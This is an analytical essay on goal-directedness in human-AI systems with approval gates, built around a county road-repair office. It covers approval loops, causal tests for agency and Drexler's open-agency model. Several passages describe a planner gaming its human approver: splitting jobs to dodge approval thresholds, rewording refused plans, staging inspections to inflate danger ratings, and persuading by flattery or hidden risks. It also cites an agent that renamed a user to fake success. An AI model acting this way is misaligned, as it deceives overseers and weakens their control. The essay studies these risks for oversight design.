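# Whose goals does a human-AI system with approval gates pursue?

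## How an approval gate works and what is being asked

Many AI systems carry out long tasks in a loop that includes a person. One AI component, the planner, proposes what to do. At a set point, called an approval gate, the software stops and waits for a person, the approver, to accept or refuse the proposal. Other AI components, the executors, carry out what the approver accepted, and the planner revises the plan based on the results. The composite is the planner, executors and approver considered as one system. The operator is the organisation that sets up the composite, chooses its measures of success and employs the approver.

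Engineers have long graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines, and that Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. Such scales measure how much a machine does without a person. They don't show whether the combined system is working towards the person's goal, the planner's, or one that neither would have put into words.

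### A county road office

The running example is a county road office with money for one repair a week. Every Monday an AI planner reviews the inspection records and contractors' prices and proposes a job. An officer approves it or sends it back, and AI executors book the crews for approved jobs. In some weeks the officer wants the most dangerous road fixed (plan A), and in others she wants the cheapest stretch fixed (plan B). The planner proposes B in most weeks, including many when she would prefer A. This lean towards B may exist because the office scored the planner on cost per mile, or it may be a by-product of training that nobody chose, but its source does not matter yet.

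### One full cycle

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system of this kind, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. Its lead component, the Orchestrator, directs other AI agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The user types a task. If the task looks unclear, the Orchestrator returns a question; otherwise it produces a plan, which is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent assigned to it. The user can keep editing the steps or asking for a new plan, with or without comments. Execution starts only when she accepts the plan by pressing the accept button or typing "accept".

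The Orchestrator then works through the steps in order. In each round it writes a short "progress ledger" assessing whether the current step is complete, which agent should act next and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, the system returns to planning, and the user must also approve the new plan. In the road office, if the crew's lorry breaks down, an executor reports the failure, the planner proposes another job, and the officer gets a second approval request.

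Magentic-UI also has gates on single actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user gets a yes-or-no prompt for actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but not for those that never are, such as scrolling a page. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, the system uses a language model to determine whether the user needs to see them, so part of what reaches the human depends on another AI component.

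An approval gate is a check on outgoing commands. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes how it works. When a model proposes a command, such as writing a file or querying a database, the software compares it with a policy. If the command matches, the software pauses the run, saves its state and waits for a human decision. If the person refuses, the command does not run, and the model receives the refusal, with any reason given, to use in its next attempt. A refusal therefore seldom settles the matter, and the officer who turns down plan B may well see it again with a better justification.

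Sometimes nobody answers a request. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system takes a safe fallback action, typically blocking the operation. For the road office, blocking means a week without repairs. This is its default outcome, which is what happens if the approver refuses and no other proposal is made. An officer who wants A but is offered only B late on a Friday may accept B because she prefers it to an idle crew.

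Approving a plan does not guarantee that the executors follow it, either. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a design in which the planner hands its plan to a general-purpose executor and nothing in the software enforces the plan's structure, so the executor can depart from it. Our officer could approve A, and an executor that finds no crew free for the dangerous road could book the cheap stretch instead. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied a design that gives the user more control, letting her decide at every step whether to proceed, give feedback or specify the action herself. Without that kind of control during execution, the approved plans are a poor record of what the composite does, and anyone who wants to know its goal has to look at which roads were mended.

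### What the approver may be able to do

The word "approver" covers people with very different powers. In the road office the officer might be able to do any of these:

- State the task. She writes "fix the most dangerous road" before the planner starts. This brings in an outcome that no proposal contained, though the planner still has to interpret her words.
- Choose from several plans. The planner sets A and B side by side and she picks. She can have A whenever she wants it, provided that A is on the list, and the planner draws up the list.
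- Edit a plan. She strikes out the cheap stretch and writes in the dangerous road.
- Only accept or refuse. She can stop B. She cannot get A until the planner proposes it.

A person's edits may pass through a model before they change the plan. In the experiments in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a language model either wrote a new plan from a person's comments or turned the comments into a list of changes to the old plan. Editing a command by hand avoids that step, but LangChain warns that large changes may cause the model to reconsider its approach and run the command more than once. By default, the model therefore gets a note saying that a person deliberately replaced its command and that it should not issue the original again.

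Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a five-level scale. At the first level, the user plans and directs the work, and at the fifth she has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. They call the user an "approver" at the fourth level, where the agent shows her its plan for information only and turns to her when it is stuck or needs a signature. Their example is an agent that writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. A fourth-level agent picks a format, asks her to confirm it, and offers alternatives if she says no, while a third-level agent may ask what she wants from a report. This difference matters a good deal for whose goals the system pursues, because a user can confirm a format without telling anyone what she wants the report for.

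Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The same road planner could work with any of the four powers above, and the operator decides which ones the officer gets. In LangChain's sample set-up, each such decision takes one line. One line lets the reviewer respond to file-writing in any of the available ways, another lets her only approve or reject database commands, and a third lets the agent read data without asking. Operators can also allow standing permissions, under which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matching operations skip the gate. AWS points out that the reviewer then exercises judgement when she grants the permission, instead of when each operation comes up. An officer who ticks "always allow jobs under £5,000" may never look at a plan B again.

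Approvers may not use the powers they have on paper. AWS warns that sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals, and Feng and colleagues list the same danger among the open problems of their fourth level. A compliant approver is one who accepts nearly every proposal, so that the proposal determines the outcome. The extreme case, in which every proposal is accepted, already exists as a software setting. To test Magentic-UI without people, Mozannar and colleagues removed the user from the team and had the system approve every action automatically.

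### Ends, means and the intentional stance

Ends are the outcomes someone seeks, and means are the ways she chooses to reach them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes them by repeatedly asking why someone wants something. In *True Believers* (1981), he observes that answers such as comfort or the absence of pain normally stop the questioning, because nobody needs a further reason to want them. People desire other things because they seem the best way to reach these ends.

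A crew went to Mill Lane because it was the cheapest stretch on the list, and the reason for choosing the cheapest was to keep spending down. The planner may have no further reason. The officer might keep spending down in February so that she can afford to fix the bad junction in March, and want the junction fixed so that nobody dies there. If so, plan B is her means to the same end that plan A serves directly, and her switching between the two plans from week to week does not show that her ends have changed.

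A human-AI composite cannot give a single set of answers to a series of "why" questions, so a test for its goals has to work from behaviour. One such test is Dennett's intentional stance, which *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced with the example of a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's moves from its program (the design stance) or from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), but the best chess computers of the time were already too complicated for either method. The opponent can instead assume that the computer will make the most rational move, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information it has. The predictions are the same whether one speaks of the computer's desires or of its "goal-specifications", and Dennett did not claim that it really has desires.

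*True Believers* turns this into a procedure. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. For the road office, one supposes that the composite has the inspection records and the price list and seeks low spending, and so predicts that next week's crew will go to the cheapest stretch. One can make this prediction without knowing how planner, officer and executors share the work. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that people can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards", so the innards can include a county officer. Goal-directedness, in this sense, is how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given outcome.

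Taken loosely, the stance would find goals everywhere. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but this adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew that it would stay there. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by Bennett, adds a further condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many cues, and no physiological account is likely to show what those ways have in common. The goal unites them. Under this "unity condition", talk of a goal adds nothing if a single line of the planner's code ("take the lowest quote") accounts for every booking. It does add something if the composite reaches the cheap stretch by a new justification one week, by splitting a job in two to stay under an approval threshold the next, and by rebooking late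 the week after.

Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but Dennett insists that its success or failure is an objective fact. He also allows that two rival ascriptions may predict about equally well, and better than any others. In weeks when the most dangerous road is also the cheapest to mend, "reduce danger" and "reduce cost" predict the same booking. Dennett thought such ties negligible in practice for human beings, because their behaviour is rich enough to rule out most readings. He thought the thermostat's goal was less determinate, because the same mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Like the thermostat, a road office that makes one booking a week gives observers little behaviour to go on, so its record may fit several goals for a long time.

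### Three questions and two rival answers

To ask whose goals the road office pursues is to ask three things at once:

1. Does the composite have a goal at all? If the officer's changing wishes and the planner's lean pull the bookings about, there may be no outcome whose pursuit predicts them better than a simple habit would.
2. Which goal is it? Low cost is one candidate and road safety another. "Whatever the officer wants that week" is a third, and it predicts different bookings from either.
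3. Is the goal the composite's own? A taxi's turns are easiest to predict from its destination, yet the destination is the passenger's. Good prediction does not settle ownership.

One answer is that the human supplies the goals. The officer decides what the repairs are for, and the AI components find ways to achieve that purpose. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a similar design, in which competing AI planners propose plans and humans choose among them with advice from AI.

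The other answer is that a compliant approver is one more component of an agentic system, so the goal the behaviour follows belongs to the whole system, whatever she would have chosen if asked. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting point for this view because it places the human who sets the task and authorises actions inside the system. However, it defines "functional agency" as autonomy in means, not in ends.

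## Drawing the boundary and listing the possible goals

We have to decide what belongs to the road office and how long to watch it before we can test either answer on it, because the same bookings can be evidence for different goals depending on those two choices.

### Who and what to count

There are at least four places to draw the line:

- The planner alone. It produces proposals, and the officer is part of the world around it, like the weather. If it has learned which plans she accepts, "get a yes" may predict its proposals better than anything to do with roads.
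- The planner and the executors. They produce bookings, and the officer is an obstacle between them. This looks like a system that seeks cheap jobs and sometimes gets stopped.
- The planner, the executors and the officer. Her refusals are now part of what the system does. If she turns down B whenever a road is bad enough to kill someone, the bookings may fit "avoid deaths, otherwise save money", which the planner's own proposals never did.
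- All of these and the county that employs her. The county chose cost per mile as the planner's score and decided how many plans she must get through in a morning. If it rewrites the score after a bad winter, the system has corrected itself. With any smaller boundary, the new score is a shock from outside.

People often describe organisations as having goals, and a whole county can be described the same way, even if it may seem too big to have one. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls anything an agent when it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Its examples include businesses that seek profits and governments that seek their citizens' safety.

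Published definitions draw the boundary in different places. Feng and colleagues define an AI agent as a compound software system, which excludes the user. Miehling and colleagues include the user but treat other humans as part of the environment, which would exclude the county. Counting the agents within the software is also hard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, describes seventeen instances of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that might count as one agent or seventeen. The same question arises for the road office if its executors are copies of one model. Drexler objects to treating many AI systems as one agent at all, so drawing a boundary around several components only identifies a possible agent to test.

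### How long to watch

Suppose the officer accepts plan B one Friday. That single approval is consistent with almost any goal. Over a week, an observer can also see whether the planner responds to a refusal by offering A or by proposing B again with a better justification. Over a year, the office may retrain the planner, the county may change the score, and the officer may get so used to pressing "accept" that she stops reading.

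*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, uses the term "temporal persistence" for whether objectives, memory, credentials and obligations survive from one step or episode to the next. If the road planner starts every Monday with no memory of the week before, a goal that lasts all year must come from something other than its memory, such as its training, the written task, the county's score or the officer's mind.

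The system's parts also change over a year. *How to Count AIs* describes an agent that begins as one version of a model, then receives new weights, new standing instructions and a new conversation, and asks at what point, if any, the original agent is gone. Replacements like these can help an observer work out which part is causing a pattern. If the county swaps the model in June and the bookings still lean towards B in July, the cause is probably something that stayed the same, such as the score or the written task, unless both models learned the lean from similar training.

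### Causal graphs and a test for agents

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. Each variable is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. For example, an arrow runs from rain to wet roads but not back, because hosing down a road does not cause rain. Deliberately changing a variable, such as by hosing down the road, is called an intervention.

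*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such graphs to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

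Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues then add a second layer that gives each variable a "mechanism", the rule that sets it. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, how slippery the ice is, and the odds of the cheese being in each place. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, there is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. There is also an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the decision rule, because if the mouse usually slides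 the wrong way, it does better by aiming away from the cheese.

The experimenter can separate ends from means with a further intervention, which stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means. Nothing further along the graph is needed to explain why the mouse responds to the cheese odds, and it stops responding to them only when its choices no longer make any difference. The experimenter can therefore tell from the mouse's behaviour alone that the cheese is the end.

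The full method repeats such comparisons for every pair of variables. It labels a variable a decision if its rule adapts in this way, and a goal if those rules adapt to it for its own sake. Decisions and goals connected by these links belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the result is correct under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that experimenters can reset any mechanism at will. No county office meets either of these two conditions, so here the method is more useful for choosing which changes to try than as a practical test.

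### The road office as a graph

Arrows go from the inspection records and prices to the planner's proposal, from the proposal and what the officer wants that week to her answer, and from the proposal and her answer to the booking. The booking affects the money spent and the danger removed, and the money spent affects the planner's score. If she refuses, the next proposal is a separate variable, with an arrow from her refusal.

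The officer's decision therefore comes between the proposal and the booking. Its effect depends on what happens after she says no. If the planner keeps rewording B until she gives in, saying no instead of yes delays the crew's trip to the cheap stretch but does not prevent it.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a case from Langlois and Everitt that is very close to an approval gate. A human can override an AI agent's actions, so the agent affects the world only through an intermediate variable, the action after any override. They find an arrow from the way overriding works to the agent's decision rule, because the agent would generally do worse if it ignored how overriding works. Similarly, a road planner that can learn has reason to adapt to the officer's habits, for instance by splitting a job that she would query at full price. Their model treats the human as part of the background, like the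 ice under the mouse. Drawing the officer this way assumes from the start that she supplies no goals. The fair way is to draw her answer as a possible decision and check whether her decision rule adapts.

The parts of the office would probably adapt to different things:

- The planner. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy frozen after training will usually not count as an agent, although the training process does. A planner built on a language model is a mixed case, because, as Miehling and colleagues note, such models adjust to what is in their context without any change to their parameters. If its instructions mention that cheap repairs now fail within a month, it may switch to A. If the county quietly changes the score, nothing happens until somebody retrains it.
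- The executors. They work around a missing crew, but if A and B swapped their effects on safety, they would still book whatever she approved.
- The officer. Humans usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences. A fully compliant approver does not do so in this job. She would hear that mending Mill Lane helps nobody and still press "accept".
- The county. It adapts slowly, by changing the score or the officer's duties, and only a long period of observation would show it.

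The thermostat shows why the period matters. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would operate as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built a different one if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, a planner that looks like a fixed rule on any given Monday may be part of a system that adapts over a year that includes its retraining.

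### One agent or several?

A system sometimes pursues a goal that none of its parts has. The standard example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is to predict accurately. The actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither part maximises the actual reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. Kenton and colleagues accept as accurate both a detailed graph with two agents and a coarser graph with one.

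Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that the coarser graph is a faithful summary. Every intervention it covers has the same result as the matching intervention on the parts, and its single agent makes choices that maximise reward. A road office could work the same way. If its planner seeks only approvals, and its officer wants only for the accident figures to confirm her judgements of danger, together they might make the roads safer without either trying to.

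Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, conversely, the whole is not an agent in any interesting sense if no component's rule ever responds to a change in any other rule. The proof assumes that the summary distinguishes all the situations the whole could respond to. An office fits this description if its planner always takes the lowest quote, its officer always accepts and its executors always obey, even if its record shows a hundred cheap bookings in a row. The result does not apply to an office with an adaptive planner and a compliant officer, because the planner still responds.

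Whether it helps to treat a system as one agent also depends on how its parts combine. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the same researchers let citizens vote on pollution levels, changed some citizens' preferences, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. With median voting, the average error was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for assuming that nothing would change. With a "random dictator" rule, treating countries as agents was less accurate than assuming no change, with an average error of 5.077 compared with 4.645. The researchers present this as a proof of concept with unrealistic assumptions. Still, it suggests that if chance largely decides whether the officer or the planner prevails each week, there may be little point in attributing a goal to the composite.

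When a human and a robot share the same goal, the method in *Discovering Agents* assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error they hope to fix. The method would also treat an officer and a planner who both want fewer deaths as one agent, so this result does not show that the composite has a goal of its own.

### What it means for agency to depend on a frame

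Leaving a variable out of the graph can change the goal that the method finds. Kenton and colleagues show this with a graph of a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the correctness of its readings. In this graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. Without the correctness variable, the thermometer becomes the goal. Likewise, a graph of the road office that ends at the officer's answer can make approval look like the goal only because the graph leaves out what happens afterward.

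Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency always depends on choices of this kind. They start from a definition with four conditions, and claim that someone has to make a choice before applying each one:

1. The system has a boundary. A person holding a stick can be counted with or without the stick.
2. It is the source of its own actions. Whether it is depends on which variables are in the graph.
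3. It has a goal. One could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having exactly that goal, or a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock, so one needs a standard for which goals are meaningful.
4. It adapts its behaviour to that goal. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive by one standard and not by another.

They call the four choices together a reference frame, and describe them as arbitrary.

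If they are right, the question of whether the composite has a goal has no answer until someone chooses a frame, and two investigators can disagree even if both have read the evidence correctly. Neither can settle the disagreement by declaring that the officer is obviously inside or outside the composite.

But once the frame is fixed, whether the bookings change when the county changes the score is still a fact about the office. Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett, but they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible. Their argument is so far philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

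Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They look for a mechanism inside the system. On their view, a system can be an agent only if how it transforms inputs changes with its past activity. This is sensible to check, but I doubt it removes the problem. An observer still has to pick the system to examine, and Kagan and colleagues say that boundaries are fuzzy when one system operates inside another.

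*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different worry. If an outside agent has to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings, another agent has to draw the boundary around that agent, and so on without end. This regress is a serious problem for a theory of what agency ultimately is, but it doesn't prevent a county auditor from doing her work, because she only has to state where she drew the boundary and what she found.

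When the question is whose goals the composite pursues, the boundary should include the planner, the executors and the officer, because leaving her out would decide the answer in advance. The county stays outside the boundary, where an investigator can vary its score and rules. The period studied should be long enough to include refusals and at least one change to the county's score or rules. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that one knows how to measure and change. "What the officer wants this week" qualifies if someone asks her on Monday before she sees the plan.

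### Five candidate goals

With that frame, there are five main candidates for the road office's goal. The written task is "fix the most dangerous road".

| Possible goal | Sign in behaviour | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The stated task | The crew goes to the road with the highest danger rating, even in weeks when the officer would rather save money | New wording |
| The officer's standing preferences, such as no deaths at the bad junction | Cheap jobs in February to pay for the junction in March, whatever the wording | News that alters what she thinks the junction needs |
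| The tendency that training gave the planner | Cheap stretches under every officer, wording and score | A different model, or retraining |
| The operator's measure of success, cost per mile | Long, easy stretches that bring down the average, even when the total bill goes up | A new formula, once the planner has learned it |
| Getting plans approved | Proposals that vary with who is on duty, and jobs split to stay under £5,000 | A new officer or new approval rules |

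Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps: working out what one wants, conveying it, and having it carried out. The candidate goals can diverge at each step. The officer may not have worked out how much she would pay to make the junction safe. If she has, the written task may leave it out. The planner may read the task correctly and still propose something else.

Some signs will fit more than one candidate goal. The planner's tendency may come from years of being scored on cost per mile, and only changing the score and retraining the planner would separate the two. *How to Count AIs* warns that two AI instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. Numerical measures, such as the one MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, can compare how well each candidate goal predicts the behaviour.

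A candidate goal also has to rule out some behaviour. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are more wanted. If it gives every outcome the same number, any behaviour is consistent with it. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a goal avoids false predictions only by making no real predictions. "The office wants whatever it ends up booking" fails for the same reason.

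### Two mistakes to avoid

Drawing the boundary around the software alone, because it keeps the logs, can hide goals that the officer's decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues show a similar problem in the actor-critic case. If an analyst treats only the critic as an agent, the graph implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, although the actor and critic together do have one. An auditor who studies only an approval-seeking planner could likewise conclude that nothing in the office is steering towards safer roads, even though the officer's refusals are.

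The officer can also shape the planner from outside the software. Another of their examples is a recommender system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its user instead of her real clicks. The design was meant to remove any incentive to manipulate her opinions. But if the developers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. A road planner trained on past approvals would similarly reflect the officer's habits, even when she is on holiday and the system approves everything automatically.

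The other mistake is to assume that the written task is the system's goal. Miehling and colleagues cite a test in a simulated workplace in which an AI agent could not find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match. Anyone checking only for a user with the right name would have approved the work. The episode shows that an agent's goal can't be inferred from its instructions alone. It doesn't show what this agent's goal was, and the agent may simply have been incompetent.

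The road planner could do something similar by requesting a new inspection of Mill Lane, the cheap stretch, in the week when its potholes look worst. Mill Lane would then move to the top of the danger ratings, the officer would approve it, and the booking would exactly match the goal "fix the most dangerous road". To tell whether the planner is really pursuing that goal, the auditor would have to check when it requests inspections and whether it ever requests one for an expensive road.

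## The case that the human supplies the ends

Eric Drexler, a researcher at RAND Europe who previously worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has made the most developed case that the human supplies the goals. Since 2019 he has argued that people can use very capable AI systems for large projects without creating an agent with its own purposes. If he is right, an officer who chooses among AI plans sets the road office's goals, even if the plans draw on far more knowledge of roads than she has.

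### From AI services to open agencies

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that wants things. Developers build AI systems to perform tasks such as translating a text or planning a route, which he calls services. In his model of "comprehensive AI services", the range of services grows until it covers almost any task, including developing new services. Some services may be agents, but the model doesn't need an agent in charge of the rest. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, illustrates the idea with a superhuman Google Translate that could handle complicated multilingual puns but wouldn't want anything, not even to get better at translating.

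A later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, arranges services of this kind in a loop. A person writes the goal as a prompt and gives it to several different AI planners, which return different plans. Independent critics help to compare the plans, most of which are discarded. Executors carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while separate monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Drexler contrasts this with a "unitary agent", which plans for its own goals, may hide its plans and may resist attempts to change its goals.

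*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his January 2026 synthesis, bases the design on how human institutions handle big projects. Spacecraft reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything involved. In the design, AI advisers point out problems and trade-offs to the people who choose, and those people can revise the ends as well as the means after seeing the results.

The road office has the same general shape, but it lacks several of the parts that Drexler relies on:

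| | Open agency | Road office |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A person writes it as a prompt | A written task, plus a score based on cost per mile |
| Plans | Several planners compete | One planner proposes one job |
| Choice | People compare plans with help from independent critics | The officer accepts or refuses |
| Action | Executors work within set times and budgets | Executors book crews for approved jobs |
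| Revision | People change the means or the ends | The planner tries again after a refusal |

The county could close most of these gaps, for instance by adding a second planner that it scores on accidents prevented. It wouldn't have to buy a different model, because Drexler is describing roles and allows that one large model could fill all of them. But two planners built on one model may share its biases, in which case both would propose the cheap stretch to the officer.

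Drexler also explains why the AI components would not bring ends of their own. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every evolved intelligence has a drive to survive. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, and survival is not part of the training objective. The tasks are also bounded. Doing "resurface this stretch by Friday for under £20,000" well means using less time and money, whereas an open-ended goal always gives a reason to acquire more. These arguments give good reason not to expect the road planner to resist replacement. They give weaker reason to think it has no bias towards plan B, because training on tasks could itself produce that bias.

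### Do rational parts add up to a rational whole?

People who discuss AI safety have often assumed that a system made of rational AI agents must act as a single agent. Drexler considers the argument for this extraordinarily weak.

He starts from a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If someone's choices meet certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if she gave each possible outcome a number, its utility, and maximised her expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. One condition rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

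A good AI service may well satisfy the theorem, but this implies very little. A system that never acts also satisfies it, as does one that values all outcomes equally or acts only once, because none of them can make inconsistent choices. The same is true of a fixed program that estimates the cost of road repairs, however clever its estimates. According to Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Drexler infers that a highly intelligent system could have a goal as small as finishing one task.

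He then turns to the whole. There is no standard way to combine several utility functions into one, and a group of consistent agents can make inconsistent choices. Voting theory has a simple example. Suppose three AI critics rank three jobs, and the office decides between any two jobs by majority vote:

- Critic 1 prefers Mill Lane to the junction, and the junction to the bridge.
- Critic 2 prefers the junction to the bridge, and the bridge to Mill Lane.
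- Critic 3 prefers the bridge to Mill Lane, and Mill Lane to the junction.

Mill Lane beats the junction by two votes to one, the junction beats the bridge, and the bridge beats Mill Lane. Each critic is consistent, but no utility function can fit the office's choices, because Mill Lane would have to have a higher utility than itself.

Rational agents can also make one another worse off. Two planners that compete for approvals might both exaggerate until the officer distrusts them and sends everything back. Still, Drexler counts rivalry as a benefit to the client, who can have one system propose a job and another criticise it.

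However, the parts may not stay in conflict. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses an argument that a market of utility maximisers will become a utility maximiser, because its members will make contracts with one another. A comment on it objects that the argument covers only one decision rule, under which the group rejects any trade that some member ranks below what it has now. Drexler answers that fixed functions cannot negotiate. That answer works for the program that estimates costs, but less well for a planner and executors that remember past weeks and could fall into an arrangement, such as generous budgets in return for quick bookings.

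Drexler's argument also shows only that the whole *need not* maximise anything, so a particular office still might. Having a utility function is also a stricter standard than being goal-directed. If the critics' preferences about which dangerous road to fix first are circular, the office may still get a dangerous road fixed every week, and an observer who assumed it seeks safety would predict its bookings well.

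### Talking to the parts separately

Drexler considers it a more fundamental objection to the single-agent picture that someone dealing with several agents can choose which to talk to. She can ask one planner for a plan and then ask its competitor what is wrong with it. Anyone who treats the two planners as a single agent assumes a limit on communication that does not exist, so the single-agent and multi-agent models have different structures.

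Being able to question the members of a system separately doesn't rule out a goal of the whole, as companies show. A customer can get a quote from the sales desk and then ask the repair desk how often the product breaks, and a tax inspector can question the accountant without the director in the room. Yet people predict companies quite well by supposing that they seek profits, which is why Korinek and Balwit count them as agents. Drexler could reply that only the owners or directors really have the goal. But he models his design on human institutions, so if an institution can pursue something that none of its members chose, an open agency might do the same.

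Separate access does give the officer a way to check what she hears. If she asks an independent critic about plan B, she may learn that repairs on Mill Lane last a month. This works only if the answers are independent. Companies often route questions through a press office and tell staff what to say. Similarly, if the critic sees only the planner's summary of a job, both AI systems' answers come from the same source. The officer also has to ask, which she may not do with forty plans to review before lunch.

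### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

A person's choice counts for less if the planners can talk her into anything. Drexler discusses this worry about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, because they too affect the world through the people they advise. He proposes optimising advice for what happens if the client follows it, instead of for what happens after the adviser gives it.

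Suppose plan X is worth 10 and plan Y is worth 6, but X is hard to explain, so the officer is much less likely to accept it. A refusal is worth 0.

| Plan | Value if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.3 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 |
| Y | 6 | 0.9 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 |

A planner optimised for results proposes Y, but it can also raise its expected result by persuading people to accept a proposal. Each extra 0.1 in the chance of acceptance adds 1.0 to the expected result of X and 0.6 to that of Y. If flattery or hiding a risk could lift X's chance of acceptance above 0.54, the planner would do better to propose X. Drexler expects such a planner to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks.

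If a planner is optimised for the results a proposal would have if accepted, it compares 10 with 6 and proposes X. Its calculation doesn't include the chance of acceptance, so it gains nothing by changing that chance.

If the officer gets only one proposal, this honesty lowers the expected result, because X brings in 3.0 on average and Y brings in 5.4. But an approval loop usually allows a second try. Suppose the planner offers X first and Y if she refuses, and her refusal of X does not affect her view of Y. The expected result is then 3.0 + (0.7 × 0.9 × 6), or 6.78, compared with 5.7 for offering Y first and X second.

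She could also see both plans at once, which is closer to what Drexler proposes. He wants advisers to offer sets of options with different costs, benefits and risks, without adding these up into a single number. The adviser can leave out an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. The officer then decides how much money to give up for how much safety, which is a decision about ends.

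Optimising given acceptance removes a motive for manipulation, but it doesn't determine what the 10 and the 6 measure. If the county values plans by cost per mile, a planner that never persuades anyone will still rank the cheapest stretch first.

### When a yes is also evidence

Drexler relies on the claim that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how probable the action is. This holds if the officer's answer carries no information about the situation, but she may know things the planner doesn't.

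Suppose half the weeks are mild and half are frosty, and the officer has seen the forecast but the planner hasn't. The county gives each week a safety score, which is 10 in a mild week and 2 in a frosty one if the crew does nothing useful. The planner can propose either of two jobs:

- Plan V clears blocked drains. It adds 3 points in any week, and she always accepts it. The average score after a yes is 9.
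- Plan W repaints signs. It adds nothing, and she accepts it only in mild weeks, when she can spare the crew. The average score after a yes is 10.

A planner optimised for results in the weeks when she accepts its plan picks the useless plan W, because her accepting W is a sign of good weather. This objective also rewards manipulating her again. If the planner fills plan V with warnings so that she accepts it only in mild weeks, V's average score in the weeks she accepts it rises from 9 to 13. But the average over all weeks falls from 9 to 7.5, because nobody clears the drains in the frost.

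To solve this, the planner should treat acceptance as an intervention and estimate what would happen if someone set the answer to yes regardless of the weather. In the notation of causal graphs, it should use the expected result given *do*(yes) instead of given yes. Plan W then averages 6 and plan V averages 9, with or without the warnings. The county could measure these averages by flipping a coin to decide in some weeks, though it might reasonably refuse to do this with dangerous roads.

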